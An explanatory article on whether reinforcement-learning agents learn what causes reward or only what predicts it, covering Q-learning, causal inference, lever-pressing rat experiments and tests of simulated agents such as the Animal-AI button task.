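# Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn what causes reward or only what predicts it

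## The difference between a cue for reward and a cause of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores the result. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control robots, and write text and code.

An agent in a simulated room with a button and a light sometimes sees the light come on, presses the button and receives a reward. After enough rounds, it goes to the button whenever the light is on. It might have learned that pressing the button produces the reward, or only that reward tends to follow the sight of the lit button, so that the sight triggers the press, much as a bell can trigger salivation in a dog. The press is a cause of reward if making it happen changes the chance of reward. The light is a cue for reward if seeing it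 changes what reward one should expect, even when nothing the agent does affects the outcome.

A cue for reward and a cause of reward look alike during training. The difference shows when someone disconnects a reward button or delivers the reward without a press. Psychologists have long made such changes in experiments with lever-pressing rats.

### Return, value and the Q-learning rule

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup as a loop in which the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action. In the simplest version, a Markov decision process, the observation reveals the whole state of the environment, meaning everything so far that affects what will happen next.

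The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

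A value function is the agent's estimate of expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V doesn't take an action as input, so an agent could learn a high V for "light on" simply because rewards tend to follow the light. Murphy points out that the simplest rule for learning V, with γ = 0, is the Rescorla–Wagner rule from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal precedes food.

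Q-learning is a widely used method for estimating Q. After each step it makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and ended up in state s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate for any action a′ the agent could take next. The bracket is an error, equal to what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far the estimate moves to correct that error.

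Murphy works through an example with a corridor of three squares, a reward of 1 just past the bottom square, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. All estimates start at 0.

- In the first episode the agent wanders about until it steps down from the third square and collects the reward, and Q(third square, down) becomes 1.
- In the second, stepping down from the second square earns nothing at once but leads to a square worth 1, so its estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
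- In the third, the estimate for stepping down from the first square becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The value of the reward has moved back one square per episode. In the third episode the agent also steps *up* from the third square, away from the reward. The estimate for that useless move becomes 0.81 too, because the agent can turn round and come back. A high Q is therefore no evidence that an action helps bring about the reward. The relevant comparison is with Q for the other actions in the same state. If Q(light on, press) and Q(light on, do nothing) are both 0.8, the light is a good cue for reward, but pressing achieves nothing.

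According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the best achievable action values whatever policy gathered the data, provided that policy explores enough. Murphy notes that the data can even come from the logs of an existing system that does no reinforcement learning. But the guarantee holds only when the state includes everything important, and logs often leave some of it out.

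Q-learning is a model-free method. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes model-free methods as distilling future rewards into a value function, a policy or both, and one-step model-based methods as learning to predict the next state. A learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action is called a world model, and the agent chooses actions by comparing the futures it predicts. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, cite model-free learning as a prime example of how well-adapted behaviour can arise without an explicit internal model of the world.

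Whether an agent is model-based or model-free does not determine whether it learns causes or cues, though. A model-free agent can estimate exactly how much reward a press causes, and a world model can be wrong about it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies cause and effect, has separate notation for each of the things the agent might have learned. P(R | press) is the probability of reward given a press, meaning the share of rounds with a press that ended in reward. This is an association, and anyone can estimate it by watching.

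P(R | do(press)) is the probability of reward under an intervention, in which somebody sets the press from outside, overriding its usual causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines an intervention by treating the environment as a collection of mechanisms, one for each variable. Intervening on an action replaces the mechanism that normally determines it and leaves the others unchanged.

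The contingency of reward on pressing is P(R | do(press)) minus P(R | do(no press)), or how much pressing changes the probability of reward.

A counterfactual question is about a particular case that has already happened. For example, if the agent pressed and the reward came, would the reward have come without the press? Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, rank three kinds of question as seeing, doing and imagining. In their driving example, a driver who asks beforehand whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about doing. Asking afterwards whether braking hard prevented the accident requires imagining, because nobody can rerun the same moment without the braking.

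A causal graph shows which variables enter into which mechanisms. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first may help determine the second, though that influence may be zero. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, which rule out any such influence.

A causal diagram of a dispenser with a button has three points, one each for the dispenser's state, the press and the reward. If a human operator can see the state and presses accordingly, arrows run from the state to both the press and the reward. The state is then a confounder, a common cause that makes press and reward go together whether or not the press causes the reward. A third arrow runs from press to reward only if the button works. An intervention on the press removes the arrow from state to press and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

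### A dispenser with a useless button

Here are some numbers for the case with no third arrow. In each round the dispenser is armed with probability 0.5. When armed, it pays with probability 0.8 whatever anyone does. Otherwise it never pays. The operator presses with probability 0.9 when the dispenser is armed and 0.1 when it is not. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected counts are these:

| Dispenser | Operator | Rounds | Rewards |
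|---|---|---|---|
| armed | presses | 450 | 360 |
| armed | does not press | 50 | 40 |
| not armed | presses | 50 | 0 |
| not armed | does not press | 450 | 0 |

Now suppose the logs have columns for the press and the reward but none for the state. There are 500 rounds with a press, and 360 of them paid:

P(R | press) = 360 / 500 = 0.72

There are 500 without a press, and 40 of them paid:

P(R | no press) = 40 / 500 = 0.08

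On these figures pressing looks nine times as good as leaving the button alone. To find the effect of pressing, let somebody press in every round regardless of the state. This does nothing to the dispenser, which is still armed half the time:

P(R | do(press)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The sum for never pressing is the same, term by term:

P(R | do(no press)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The contingency is zero. The whole gap of 0.64 in the logs arises because the operator pressed mostly in rounds that were going to deliver a reward anyway. A press in the logs is good evidence that the dispenser was armed (450 of the 500 presses came in armed rounds), but it did not cause the reward.

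The counterfactual probability differs from both pairs of figures. If the operator pressed and the reward came in a given round, the dispenser must have been armed. The press played no part in producing the reward, so the reward would certainly have come without it. The counterfactual probability of reward without the press is therefore 1, whereas P(R | do(no press)) was 0.4, because the counterfactual takes into account that the reward came in that round.

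A log of a million rounds would estimate the 0.72 more precisely but leave it just as misleading. Lange and Kording make this point against the hope that scale alone will teach machines about causes. In their example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, which is a poor reason to tell a struggling student to work less. No amount of such data can show whether working less raises grades. That requires either outside knowledge about which causal explanations are plausible or another kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

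The dispenser shows why. Suppose a second machine has no armed state and its button works. It gives a reward with probability 0.72 after a press and 0.08 otherwise, and its operator tosses a coin to decide whether to press. Presses and rewards occur together with the same frequencies in both machines' logs, but pressing affects the reward only on the second machine. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for sequences of decisions in which hidden factors may affect both actions and outcomes. For any such environment, there is another that produces the same observed transitions and average rewards but responds differently to intervention.

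(The working button also shows that knowing the effects of interventions can leave the counterfactual open. If a press on that machine has just paid, the chance that it would have paid anyway could be anything from zero to one in nine, depending on whether the rounds that pay without a press are among those that pay with one.)

Confounding can make a useless action look useful, and it can also make the worse of two actions look better. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the records omit them. Physicians give treatment A to patients aged 0.8 and over and treatment B to everybody else. Patients recover on A if they are younger than 0.4, and on B only if they are younger than some lower limit, say 0.2. Nobody in the records recovers on A, since everyone who received it was too old, while a quarter of those on B recover.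 An agent that picked the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate would therefore choose B, even though giving everyone A would cure 40 percent of patients and giving everyone B would cure only 20 percent.

There are two ways to test whether pressing causes reward. If the logs record the dispenser's state, one can compare rounds with and without a press separately for armed and unarmed rounds. The reward rate is 0.8 in armed rounds and zero in unarmed rounds, with or without a press. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives 0.4 for each action. Alternatively, the agent can do the pressing itself, on a schedule unrelated to whether the dispenser is armed.

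The same learning rule can learn either what predicts reward or what causes it, depending on where its data came from. If each round is a complete episode, Q-learning on the operator's logs, with no column for the state, settles at 0.72 for pressing and 0.08 for not pressing. A world model trained on the same logs would also overestimate reward after a press. Q-learning on the agent's own random presses settles at 0.4 for both, though whether this makes trial-and-error learning inherently causal is disputed.

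### Three grades of causal knowledge

Now suppose the button works. When the light is on, pressing the button releases a food pellet with probability 0.8, and no pellet comes without a press. "The agent knows the button causes reward" could still mean more than one thing, and later experiments test for different meanings.

An agent that correctly estimates the action's effect expects a reward of 0.8 from pressing the button with the light on and 0 from leaving the button alone. A table of Q values can hold these estimates. The table records only how much reward to expect and has no entry for pellets.

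An agent with a representation of the outcome has learned that the press produces a pellet and, separately, what a pellet is worth. If pellets become worthless, it can combine the two pieces and stop pressing at once, whereas an agent with only the Q value has to press without reward before its estimate falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers the estimate by 10%, and after seven presses it is still 0.38.

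An agent with a reusable model of the system has learned how the parts affect one another, such as that the button closes a circuit and the circuit opens a hatch. If a lever replaces the button, or the button's wire is cut, the agent can work out what will happen before trying it. Lange and Kording regard this as a human strength, since people can build a causal model of a situation they have never met and act on it, often correctly. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reports a stricter criterion from the study of animals, by which a creature understands a causal relation only if it can see or suppose something that mediates between the two events. An agent that linked pressing the button directly to receiving a pellet would not meet this criterion.

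These grades are rough. Torresan and Baltieri treat causal understanding as a matter of degree, and describe it by how explicit the causal information is, what sources it comes from and how well the agent integrates it. An agent can also meet a higher grade without meeting a lower one. For example, an agent that learns from the operator's logs could form a detailed model in which presses release pellets, and so represent a definite outcome for an action that has no effect.

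Reward earned in training cannot separate the grades, because it depends only on what the agent does. With the working button, the best policy is to press when the light is on. An agent with a full model of the circuit will do that, and so will an agent that expects a pellet, one that has only the number 0.8, and one that presses by reflex when the light is on. All four earn the same return. Similarly, capuchin monkeys can learn, after long trial and error, to push food out of a tube with a stick, but researchers still doubt that they understand why the successful push works.

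With the useless button, the return carries even less information. If there is no penalty for pressing, an agent that always presses and one that never does both average 0.4 a round, so the return is the same whether or not an agent falsely believes the button works. A penalty of 0.05 per press would lower the first agent's average to 0.35, and training could then discourage pressing. Even then, an agent that stopped pressing might have learned only that presses are followed by slightly less reward.

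To learn more, an experimenter has to change something after training and watch what the agent does before it has time to relearn, or at least measure how quickly it adjusts. The right change depends on the grade being tested. Delivering pellets at the same rate whether or not the agent presses removes the effect of pressing but leaves the light as good a cue as before. Making the pellets worthless tests for a representation of the outcome, and rewiring the room tests for a model of how the room works.

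## How experiments with lever-pressing rats separate causes from cues

A conditioning chamber is a small box with a lever, a food cup, lights and speakers. Psychologists train a rat to press the lever for food, then change one thing and see whether its behavior changes. They can give the rat food without a lever press, make the food unappealing, or let the rat turn on a sound that it has previously only heard. Tests of artificial agents borrow from all these designs.

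### Giving food away

Contingency degradation means adding free rewards until pressing makes little or no difference. Suppose a rat presses in 200 of the 1,000 seconds in a session. In each second with a press, the chamber delivers a pellet with probability 0.05, and it delivers none otherwise. The rat earns about 10 pellets, and the contingency is

P(R | press) − P(R | no press) = 10/200 − 0/800 = 0.05

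Now the experimenter adds free pellets, with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. That comes to about 40 more pellets, and the contingency becomes

P(R | press) − P(R | no press) = 10/200 − 40/800 = 0

A press pays exactly as often as before. If the rat presses only because food has so often followed a press, it should carry on. If it has learned how much difference pressing makes, it should slow down. (Chance alone decides which presses pay, so there is no hidden common cause here, and the figures are also the effects of intervening.)

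A rat given free pellets might also press less because it is full or busy at the food cup. Experimenters therefore train two actions that earn different foods and give away only one of the foods. General fullness should reduce both actions, while the loss of contingency should reduce only the action whose food now comes free. *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions* (Perez and Urcelay, 2025) describes a recent experiment of this kind by Crimmins and colleagues. The rats worked a single lever that moved in two directions, so any attraction to the lever itself applied equally to both actions. They cut back on the action that no longer made its food more likely.

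It is less clear what a rat has to know to do this. *Continuous-time Bayesian causal structure learning explains dopamine and behavioral anomalies* (Vastola, 2025) models a related effect, in which free rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue for reward. In the model, possible causes compete to explain each reward. Free rewards are evidence that rewards sometimes occur on their own, so the cue may not have caused every reward that follows it. If a second cue announces the free rewards, the ambiguity and the effect both disappear. But an animal could pass the lever test without knowing what pressing produces, because a table of Q values is enough. If only immediate reward counts, Q(press) stays at 0.05 while Q(do nothing) rises from 0 to 0.05, so an agent with even a slight penalty for pressing will stop.

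### Spoiling the food

Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test whether the animal expects a particular outcome. Under the standard definition, set out in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, a goal-directed action combines knowledge of what the action causes with the current value of that outcome. Devaluation changes the value without changing the knowledge.

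As Perez and Urcelay recount, Adams and Dickinson introduced the technique in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food while a second food arrived whether or not the rats pressed. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the food they had pressed for, until the rats refused it. They did the same to a control group with the free food. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

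The test has to run without food. If the spoiled pellets still arrived, a rat could press, taste one and learn that pressing now leads to bad food. Even an agent with only a Q value would press less after enough of these experiences. Without food, a rat can cut back early only by combining what pressing brings with what that food is now worth. Pressing falls in both groups anyway because it no longer produces food, so the evidence is the difference between them. The control rats have also been ill, so sickness or a general loss of appetite can't explain a difference.

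If lever-pressing is goal-directed, rats whose earned food was devalued should press less than the controls. The two groups should press equally if it is a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press without any thought of the pellet. Adams and Dickinson found that the first group pressed less. But other experiments have produced habits, for example by training for much longer or by offering only one action and one reward, so the same animal can pass or fail this test depending on how it was trained. The results of the two designs also agree to some extent, since Crimmins and colleagues found that devaluation had a stronger effect on the action that still affected reward.

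### A tone that occurs and a tone the rat produces

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats can work out the effect of an action they have never tried, which neither of the previous designs does. They taught the rats by observation alone and then gave them a lever for the first time.

For six days the rats were exposed to three kinds of event in mixed order. In the first, a light came on for ten seconds and then a tone sounded. In the second, the light came on and then sugar water arrived. In the third, a noise sounded as sugar water arrived. This training was meant to make the rats treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar, and the noise as a direct cause of the sugar.

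The experimenters then gave the rats a lever. Each press produced the tone for some rats and the noise for others. It also played the same sound at the same moment to a yoked rat in the next chamber, whose own lever did nothing. The experimenters delivered no sugar during this test, and counted how often each rat poked its nose into the sugar dispenser during the sound to measure whether it expected sugar.

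A rat that hears the tone unexpectedly has reason to think the light came on unnoticed, which would make sugar likely, but a rat that has just produced the tone by pressing the lever does not. In a causal graph, the press removes the arrow from light to tone, so the tone is no longer evidence that the light came on. On an associative account, the tone makes the rat think of the light, which makes it think of sugar, no matter what produced the tone.

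| Sound in the test | Causal model predicts | Associative links predict | Nose pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, unprompted | sugar expected | sugar expected | many |
| Tone, from rat's own press | little reason to expect sugar | sugar expected | fewer |
| Noise, unprompted | sugar expected | sugar expected | many |
| Noise, from rat's own press | sugar expected | sugar expected | many |

The noise groups control for a simpler explanation, that the rats expect no sugar after any press because they have never earned any with this lever. If that were so, pressing would also have reduced poking in response to the noise, but it didn't.

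The result is less solid than it looks in the table. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) reports that the analysis included 23 of the 32 rats. Five were excluded because they had not learned to respond to the light, and the data from four were lost to faulty equipment. The most important comparison tested whether producing the sound made more of a difference for the tone than for the noise. Its p-value was 0.05, exactly the conventional threshold, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20.

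A second experiment replaced the noise with a causal chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before sugar. After this training, a rat that makes the tone should expect the light and then sugar, just as a rat that only hears the tone should. Rats with common-cause training again poked less when they produced the tone than when they only heard it, while chain-trained rats showed no significant difference. But chain-trained rats poked rather little in either condition, which left less room for a drop. The effect also differed significantly between the two kinds of training only from 10 to 20 seconds after the tone had ended, and not during the tone, when rats with common-cause training should have expected the sugar.

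### Pressing and poking

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) proposed a much simpler explanation in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*. A rat that has just pressed the lever is still at the lever, which interferes with poking its nose into the dispenser. It may expect sugar as much as a rat that has not just pressed the lever, but check the dispenser less.

Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that rats that produced the noise poked often, and that rats that produced the tone pressed the lever about as often over the session as their yoked partners (21 times versus 19). But a session total does not show what a rat was doing during the tone, and a programming error had lost all the lever data for the second experiment.

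Dwyer and colleagues repeated both experiments and recorded lever presses during the sounds. Rats poked less in the conditions where they pressed more. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, report that the repeat did not reproduce the crucial contrast, in which producing the tone reduces poking only after common-cause training. Without that contrast, the causal reading has little support, because a drop that follows every kind of training doesn't show that the rats were reasoning about the light. They also cite a 2008 study by Leising and colleagues, including Blaisdell, as evidence for the causal reading.

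Dwyer and Burgess don't claim to have shown that rats cannot reason about causes. In their example, rain wets both the windows and the washing on the line, while a sprinkler wets only the windows. Someone busy turning on the sprinkler at the front of the house can't fetch the washing from the back, but may still understand that it is dry. Their argument relies on Morgan's Canon, an old rule in the study of animal minds against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain the behaviour.

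### Feeding as a sequence

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, thought both sides were wrong. They ran the common-cause procedure with ten rats that could produce the tone and ten yoked partners, and recorded every tenth of a second whether each rat was at the lever, at the food cup or at the far wall. They clearly replicated the main effect, with rats nosing the cup less during a tone they had made.

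The more detailed record showed behaviour that neither explanation predicts. Just before they pressed, the rats nosed the cup more than their partners did. During the tone their nosing fell below its usual level, but losing the expectation of food should only have returned it to that level. Competition from the lever could not explain this drop either. Delay alone would fit the data only if touching the lever held a rat up for 14 seconds, with the food cup about five centimetres away. Rats that had just pressed were also at the far wall at least as often as their partners.

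Bowers and Timberlake explain pressing and nosing as stages of feeding. In their view, a hungry rat searches, noses the place where food appears, and then seizes whatever is about the size of prey, which in this chamber is the lever. Grabbing the lever starts the tone, so the tone begins just after the rat has switched from nosing to grabbing. The strongest evidence comes from the yoked rats, whose levers had no effect. Their nosing rose before they touched the lever, dipped below normal around the touch, and then rose again. Because nosing dips even when the touch produces no tone, the dip can't come from the rat reasoning that it produced one.

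Bowers and Timberlake also found a gap in the original argument. The tone is evidence about sugar only if the rat doesn't know whether the light came on. A rat in the chamber can see that the light is off, so it should ignore the tone whether or not it pressed the lever. Blaisdell and colleagues assumed that rats act as if the light came on but went unnoticed, and removed the bulb before the test in their second experiment. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that the rats might have inferred some unseen common cause of the tone and the sugar, in which case pressing the lever should still affect how they respond to the tone. They add that the failure of one theory of causal reasoning does not show that rats lack causal reasoning.

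### Does the order of events matter?

If rats reason about causes, it should matter whether the supposed cause came before its effects. Sawa and Kurihara (2014), in *The effect of temporal information among events on Bayesian causal inference*, trained one group of rats with a first signal that came before both a second signal and sugar water. For another group, the first signal occurred at the same time as each of them, which made it a poor candidate for their cause. Both groups then got a lever that produced the second signal.

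Over the first three presentations of the signal, the rats trained with events in sequence poked less. Other rats with the same two kinds of training heard the signal at times unrelated to their own pressing, and these groups hardly differed, averaging 2.7 and 2.4 pokes. Rats in both main groups had just pressed a lever, so pressing alone can't explain why one group poked less than the other.

This result doesn't settle the dispute, because the rats that poked less had also pressed about twice as often (14 times against 7), as response competition predicts. Sawa and Kurihara answer that, within each group, the rats that pressed more did not poke significantly less. Dwyer and Burgess had already argued that competition need only appear between conditions, since a more active rat may press and poke more.

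### A chain of associations

Another reply, *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats* (Polack, McConnell and Miller, 2012), accepts that rats behave as if they understood causes and asks whether simple associations could produce that behaviour. Rats first produced a harmless tone ten times by pressing a lever. The researchers then removed the lever and played the tone twice, each time just before a burst of unpleasantly loud clicks. When the lever was returned, these rats pressed it less than rats that had heard the tone and the clicks at separate times, though pressing had never led to clicks.

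Rats in other groups no longer avoided the lever after hearing 24 bursts of clicks on their own, which wore off the unpleasantness, or after hearing the tone 60 times without clicks. So the avoidance needed both links of a chain, from press to tone and from tone to clicks. Polack and colleagues conclude that causal learning may consist of such chains, in people as well as rats. They count even a false belief in a cause as causal learning, as with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's superstitious pigeons.

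In *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that Polack and colleagues equate goal-directed behaviour with intervention, and so skip the question of whether the rat treats its own action as special. The design can't answer that question anyway. If the tone causes the clicks, making the tone should produce them, so a causal model and a chain of associations both predict less pressing. Separating these two explanations would require teaching the rats that something else causes both the tone and the clicks. A causal reasoner would then have no reason to avoid making the tone.

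### What a delay does

In all of these experiments, the events occur close together. When a reward comes late, rats press less and people become less sure that they caused it. Reed (2023), in *Stimulus control and delayed outcomes in a human causality judgement task*, asked volunteers to judge how far pressing the space bar made a triangle flash on a screen. Each press had a 0.5 chance of working, with or without a delay, but the ratings were lower when the flash came three seconds late. A signal during the gap raised them again, so the volunteers were judging by timing as well as by contingency.

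In *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) tested whether delaying a reward changes the effect of devaluing it. Their rats pressed one lever for a food that arrived immediately and, in a different chamber, another lever for a different food that arrived 20 seconds later. After six days, they devalued one of the foods by letting the rats eat their fill of it, then tested the rats without reward. The rats pressed less for the devalued food if it had arrived immediately in training, but not if it had been delayed.

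A second experiment suggests why the delay made rats insensitive to devaluation. The delay no longer had this effect when the rats spent time in the chamber just before each training session, with no lever and no food. During a 20-second delay, the chamber is the cue most consistently present with the food, so rats may associate the food with the chamber instead of the press. Time in the chamber without food weakens that association.

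Perez and Urcelay looked for the same effect in 290 people, who played stockbrokers in an online or laboratory game. One key bought shares in one company, and another key bought shares in a second. Confirmation of a purchase appeared at once in one city and five seconds later in the other. The players then learned that one company had crashed and the other was doing well, and carried on trading without feedback.

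The delay reduced pressing during training in all three experiments. In the first, players pressed roughly 89 times in two minutes with immediate feedback and 54 times with delayed feedback. The devaluation results are weaker. With all the players pooled, they favoured the healthier company when its feedback had been immediate (p = 0.004) and showed no preference when it had been delayed (p = 0.87), and the difference between the two was significant (p = 0.018). But no single experiment showed that difference in the planned analysis, including the third, which had 198 players to give it a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. A later analysis that allowed for individual differences found it in the first and third experiments.

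Delaying a reward could weaken the response to devaluation in two ways. One is ordinary discounting, in which the rat values a later reward less but still expects the action to produce it. Perez and Urcelay argue instead that delay weakens the learned link between action and outcome. In their theory, the brain tracks how rates of action and reward rise and fall together over short stretches of time, and a delayed reward falls in a different stretch from the action that produced it. They say that discounting alone would make devaluation equally effective with and without a delay. That conclusion seems hasty, because if a delayed reward was worth less to begin with, devaluation has less value to remove.

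Perez and Urcelay's better evidence comes from what players knew about the keys. When asked which key bought which company, players averaged 1.24 correct answers out of 2 for the city with immediate feedback and 0.96 for the city with delayed feedback. Discounting would not make players forget what a key does. However, players who knew more did not respond more strongly to the crash, so the study does not show that players became less sensitive to it because they knew less. Perez and Urcelay also mention a simpler possibility, that players kept pressing during the five-second delay and lost track of which press had earned which confirmation.

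### Crediting an action without knowing how it works

That last difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action was responsible for a reward. Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, studied it with a task in which people chose between pictures C and D and got nothing either way. Later they chose between E and F, and received a reward if they had chosen C, whether they picked E or F. To do well, a person has to credit C and ignore the choice that immediately preceded the reward.

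Somebody who always picks C has solved that problem but may not know how C leads to the reward. Layadi (2026), in *Neural Basis of Causal Learning in Reward-Guided Decision Making*, describes a project with mice that aims to separate the two abilities. An animal can learn that a seemingly neutral action makes a later reward more likely through value spreading back from the reward to the action, as it did one square at a time in Murphy's corridor. Causal inference, as Layadi uses the term, requires an explicit model that the animal can apply to new situations and to questions about what would have happened otherwise.

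## Training an agent to press a button in a virtual chamber

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated laboratory in which a program takes the animal's place. One of its demonstrations is a conditioning chamber with a button instead of a lever.

The arena is a square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across that sees a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels. A beige pillar with a blue button stands near one side of the arena, enclosed by walls on three sides so that the agent has to approach from the front. When the agent runs into the button, a green ball appears beside it. Touching the ball earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which encourages it to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

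Voudouris and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for two million steps each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is model-free and directly adjusts its policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and improves its policy using the futures that model predicts. One agent of each kind started every episode at a random place in the arena. The other followed a five-stage curriculum, much as animal trainers shape behaviour in small steps. In the first three stages it started 2.5, 8.5 and then 18.5 units from the button. At the shortest distance, it would probably hit the button by accident. In the fourth stage it also started at a random position to the side, and in the fifth it could start anywhere. Each stage lasted 400,000 steps and mixed in the earlier stages.

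The four trained agents then played 100 test episodes each, as did an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

| Agent | Result | p-value against random moves |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no curriculum | never learned to press | 0.31 |
| PPO, curriculum | solved some layouts | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rules | found the button but often failed to press it | 0.36 |
| Dreamer-v3, no curriculum | succeeded | below 0.000001 |
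| Dreamer-v3, curriculum | succeeded more often | below 0.000001 |

The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. Dreamer-v3 did significantly better with the curriculum than without it (p = 0.036), but the test compared 100 episodes from one trained network with 100 from another. Training a second pair from different random starting points might have given a different gap.

PPO may have failed because it received too few rewards to learn from. An agent that starts far away gets no reward until it happens to reach the front of the button and then touches the ball. PPO's failure therefore doesn't show that model-free agents can't learn what a button does.

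### Running into a blue object

Dreamer-v3's success is also hard to interpret. The agent presses the button by running into it, so approaching the button is almost the same as pressing it. An agent that heads for blue things and then for green things would score as well as one that knew the blue button produced the green ball. Value spreading back from the ball to the sight of the button could be enough to make the agent approach the button.

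Even an agent with a world model may not learn that touching the button makes the ball appear. In training, the ball always appeared when the agent touched the button, and always while the agent was close to it. The model could therefore learn to predict the ball from a close view of something blue instead.

Voudouris and colleagues designed the experiment to show what the platform could do, and did not run the controls that would separate these possibilities. Several would be easy to add. Experimenters can set the button's chance of producing a ball and the place where the ball appears, and the environment includes dispensers that release rewards without a press. The two accounts predict roughly the following:

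| Change after training | Agent drawn to the button | Agent that has learned what pressing does |
|---|---|---|
| Button disconnected, no balls | runs into it, less and less often | presses it, less and less often |
| Balls appear beside the button at the same rate without a press | still runs into the button | waits nearby without pressing |
| Pressing makes the ball appear across the room | stays near the button | presses, then searches elsewhere |
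| Ball appears long after the press | keeps running into the button | presses once, then waits |

Disconnecting the button shows whether pressing depends on reward at all, but not whether the agent has learned that pressing causes reward or only that it predicts reward. Giving the agent balls without a press is a better test of that, for the same reason as giving free food in the rat experiments. But the agent needs time to discover the change, and pressing must have some drawback, such as requiring a detour.

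The tests with a distant or late ball are harder to interpret. An agent that has learned to expect a ball to appear immediately beside the button might press again when it doesn't, and an agent without memory can't know that it has already pressed. None of the four changes would show whether an agent expects a ball or only has a high Q value for pressing.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison for experiments on learned helplessness, in which an animal or agent that could not control bad outcomes later fails to avoid them. A control copy of the agent takes the same actions and receives the same rewards, but its rewards don't depend on its actions. Taken literally, this can't work for an agent that learns only from its experience, because a copy that sees the same pictures, makes the same moves and receives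 the same rewards at the same moments has the same training data and will learn the same policy. The copy must sometimes not press the button to discover that balls come without a press, so it would have to choose its own moves while balls appeared on the first agent's schedule.

### A banker and a far corner

An agent trained on a video game developed a habit that looks more like a mistaken belief about causes. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained a model-free method called A2C (advantage actor-critic) on *Invest*, a game in which the player collects coins and can hand them to three bankers. Walking onto a banker costs points at once. The banker then disappears and pays out later:

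| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in game steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

Early in training, the agent ran into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped investing with Blue, then Red, then Green. Later it went back to investing, but only with Green. In all five training runs, the finished agent invested with Green, ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker returned, the agent ran back, invested again and went back to its corner. Some agents used the top corner and others the bottom.

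The corner has no effect on the payout. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent wandered off after an early investment, happened to be in the corner when the reward came, and never had much reason to change. They compare this with an experiment on pigeons.

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage and gave them food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a distinct routine. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. After the food stopped, a bird that had started hopping from side to side hopped more than 10,000 times before it gave up. Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when food arrived, so it did that more, which made it more likely to be doing the same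 thing when food next arrived.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) disputed this explanation in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, arguing that regular feeding brings out certain kinds of behaviour at certain times between meals, whether or not food once happened to follow that behaviour. Steele (2019) notes that Skinner also left out many details of his method.

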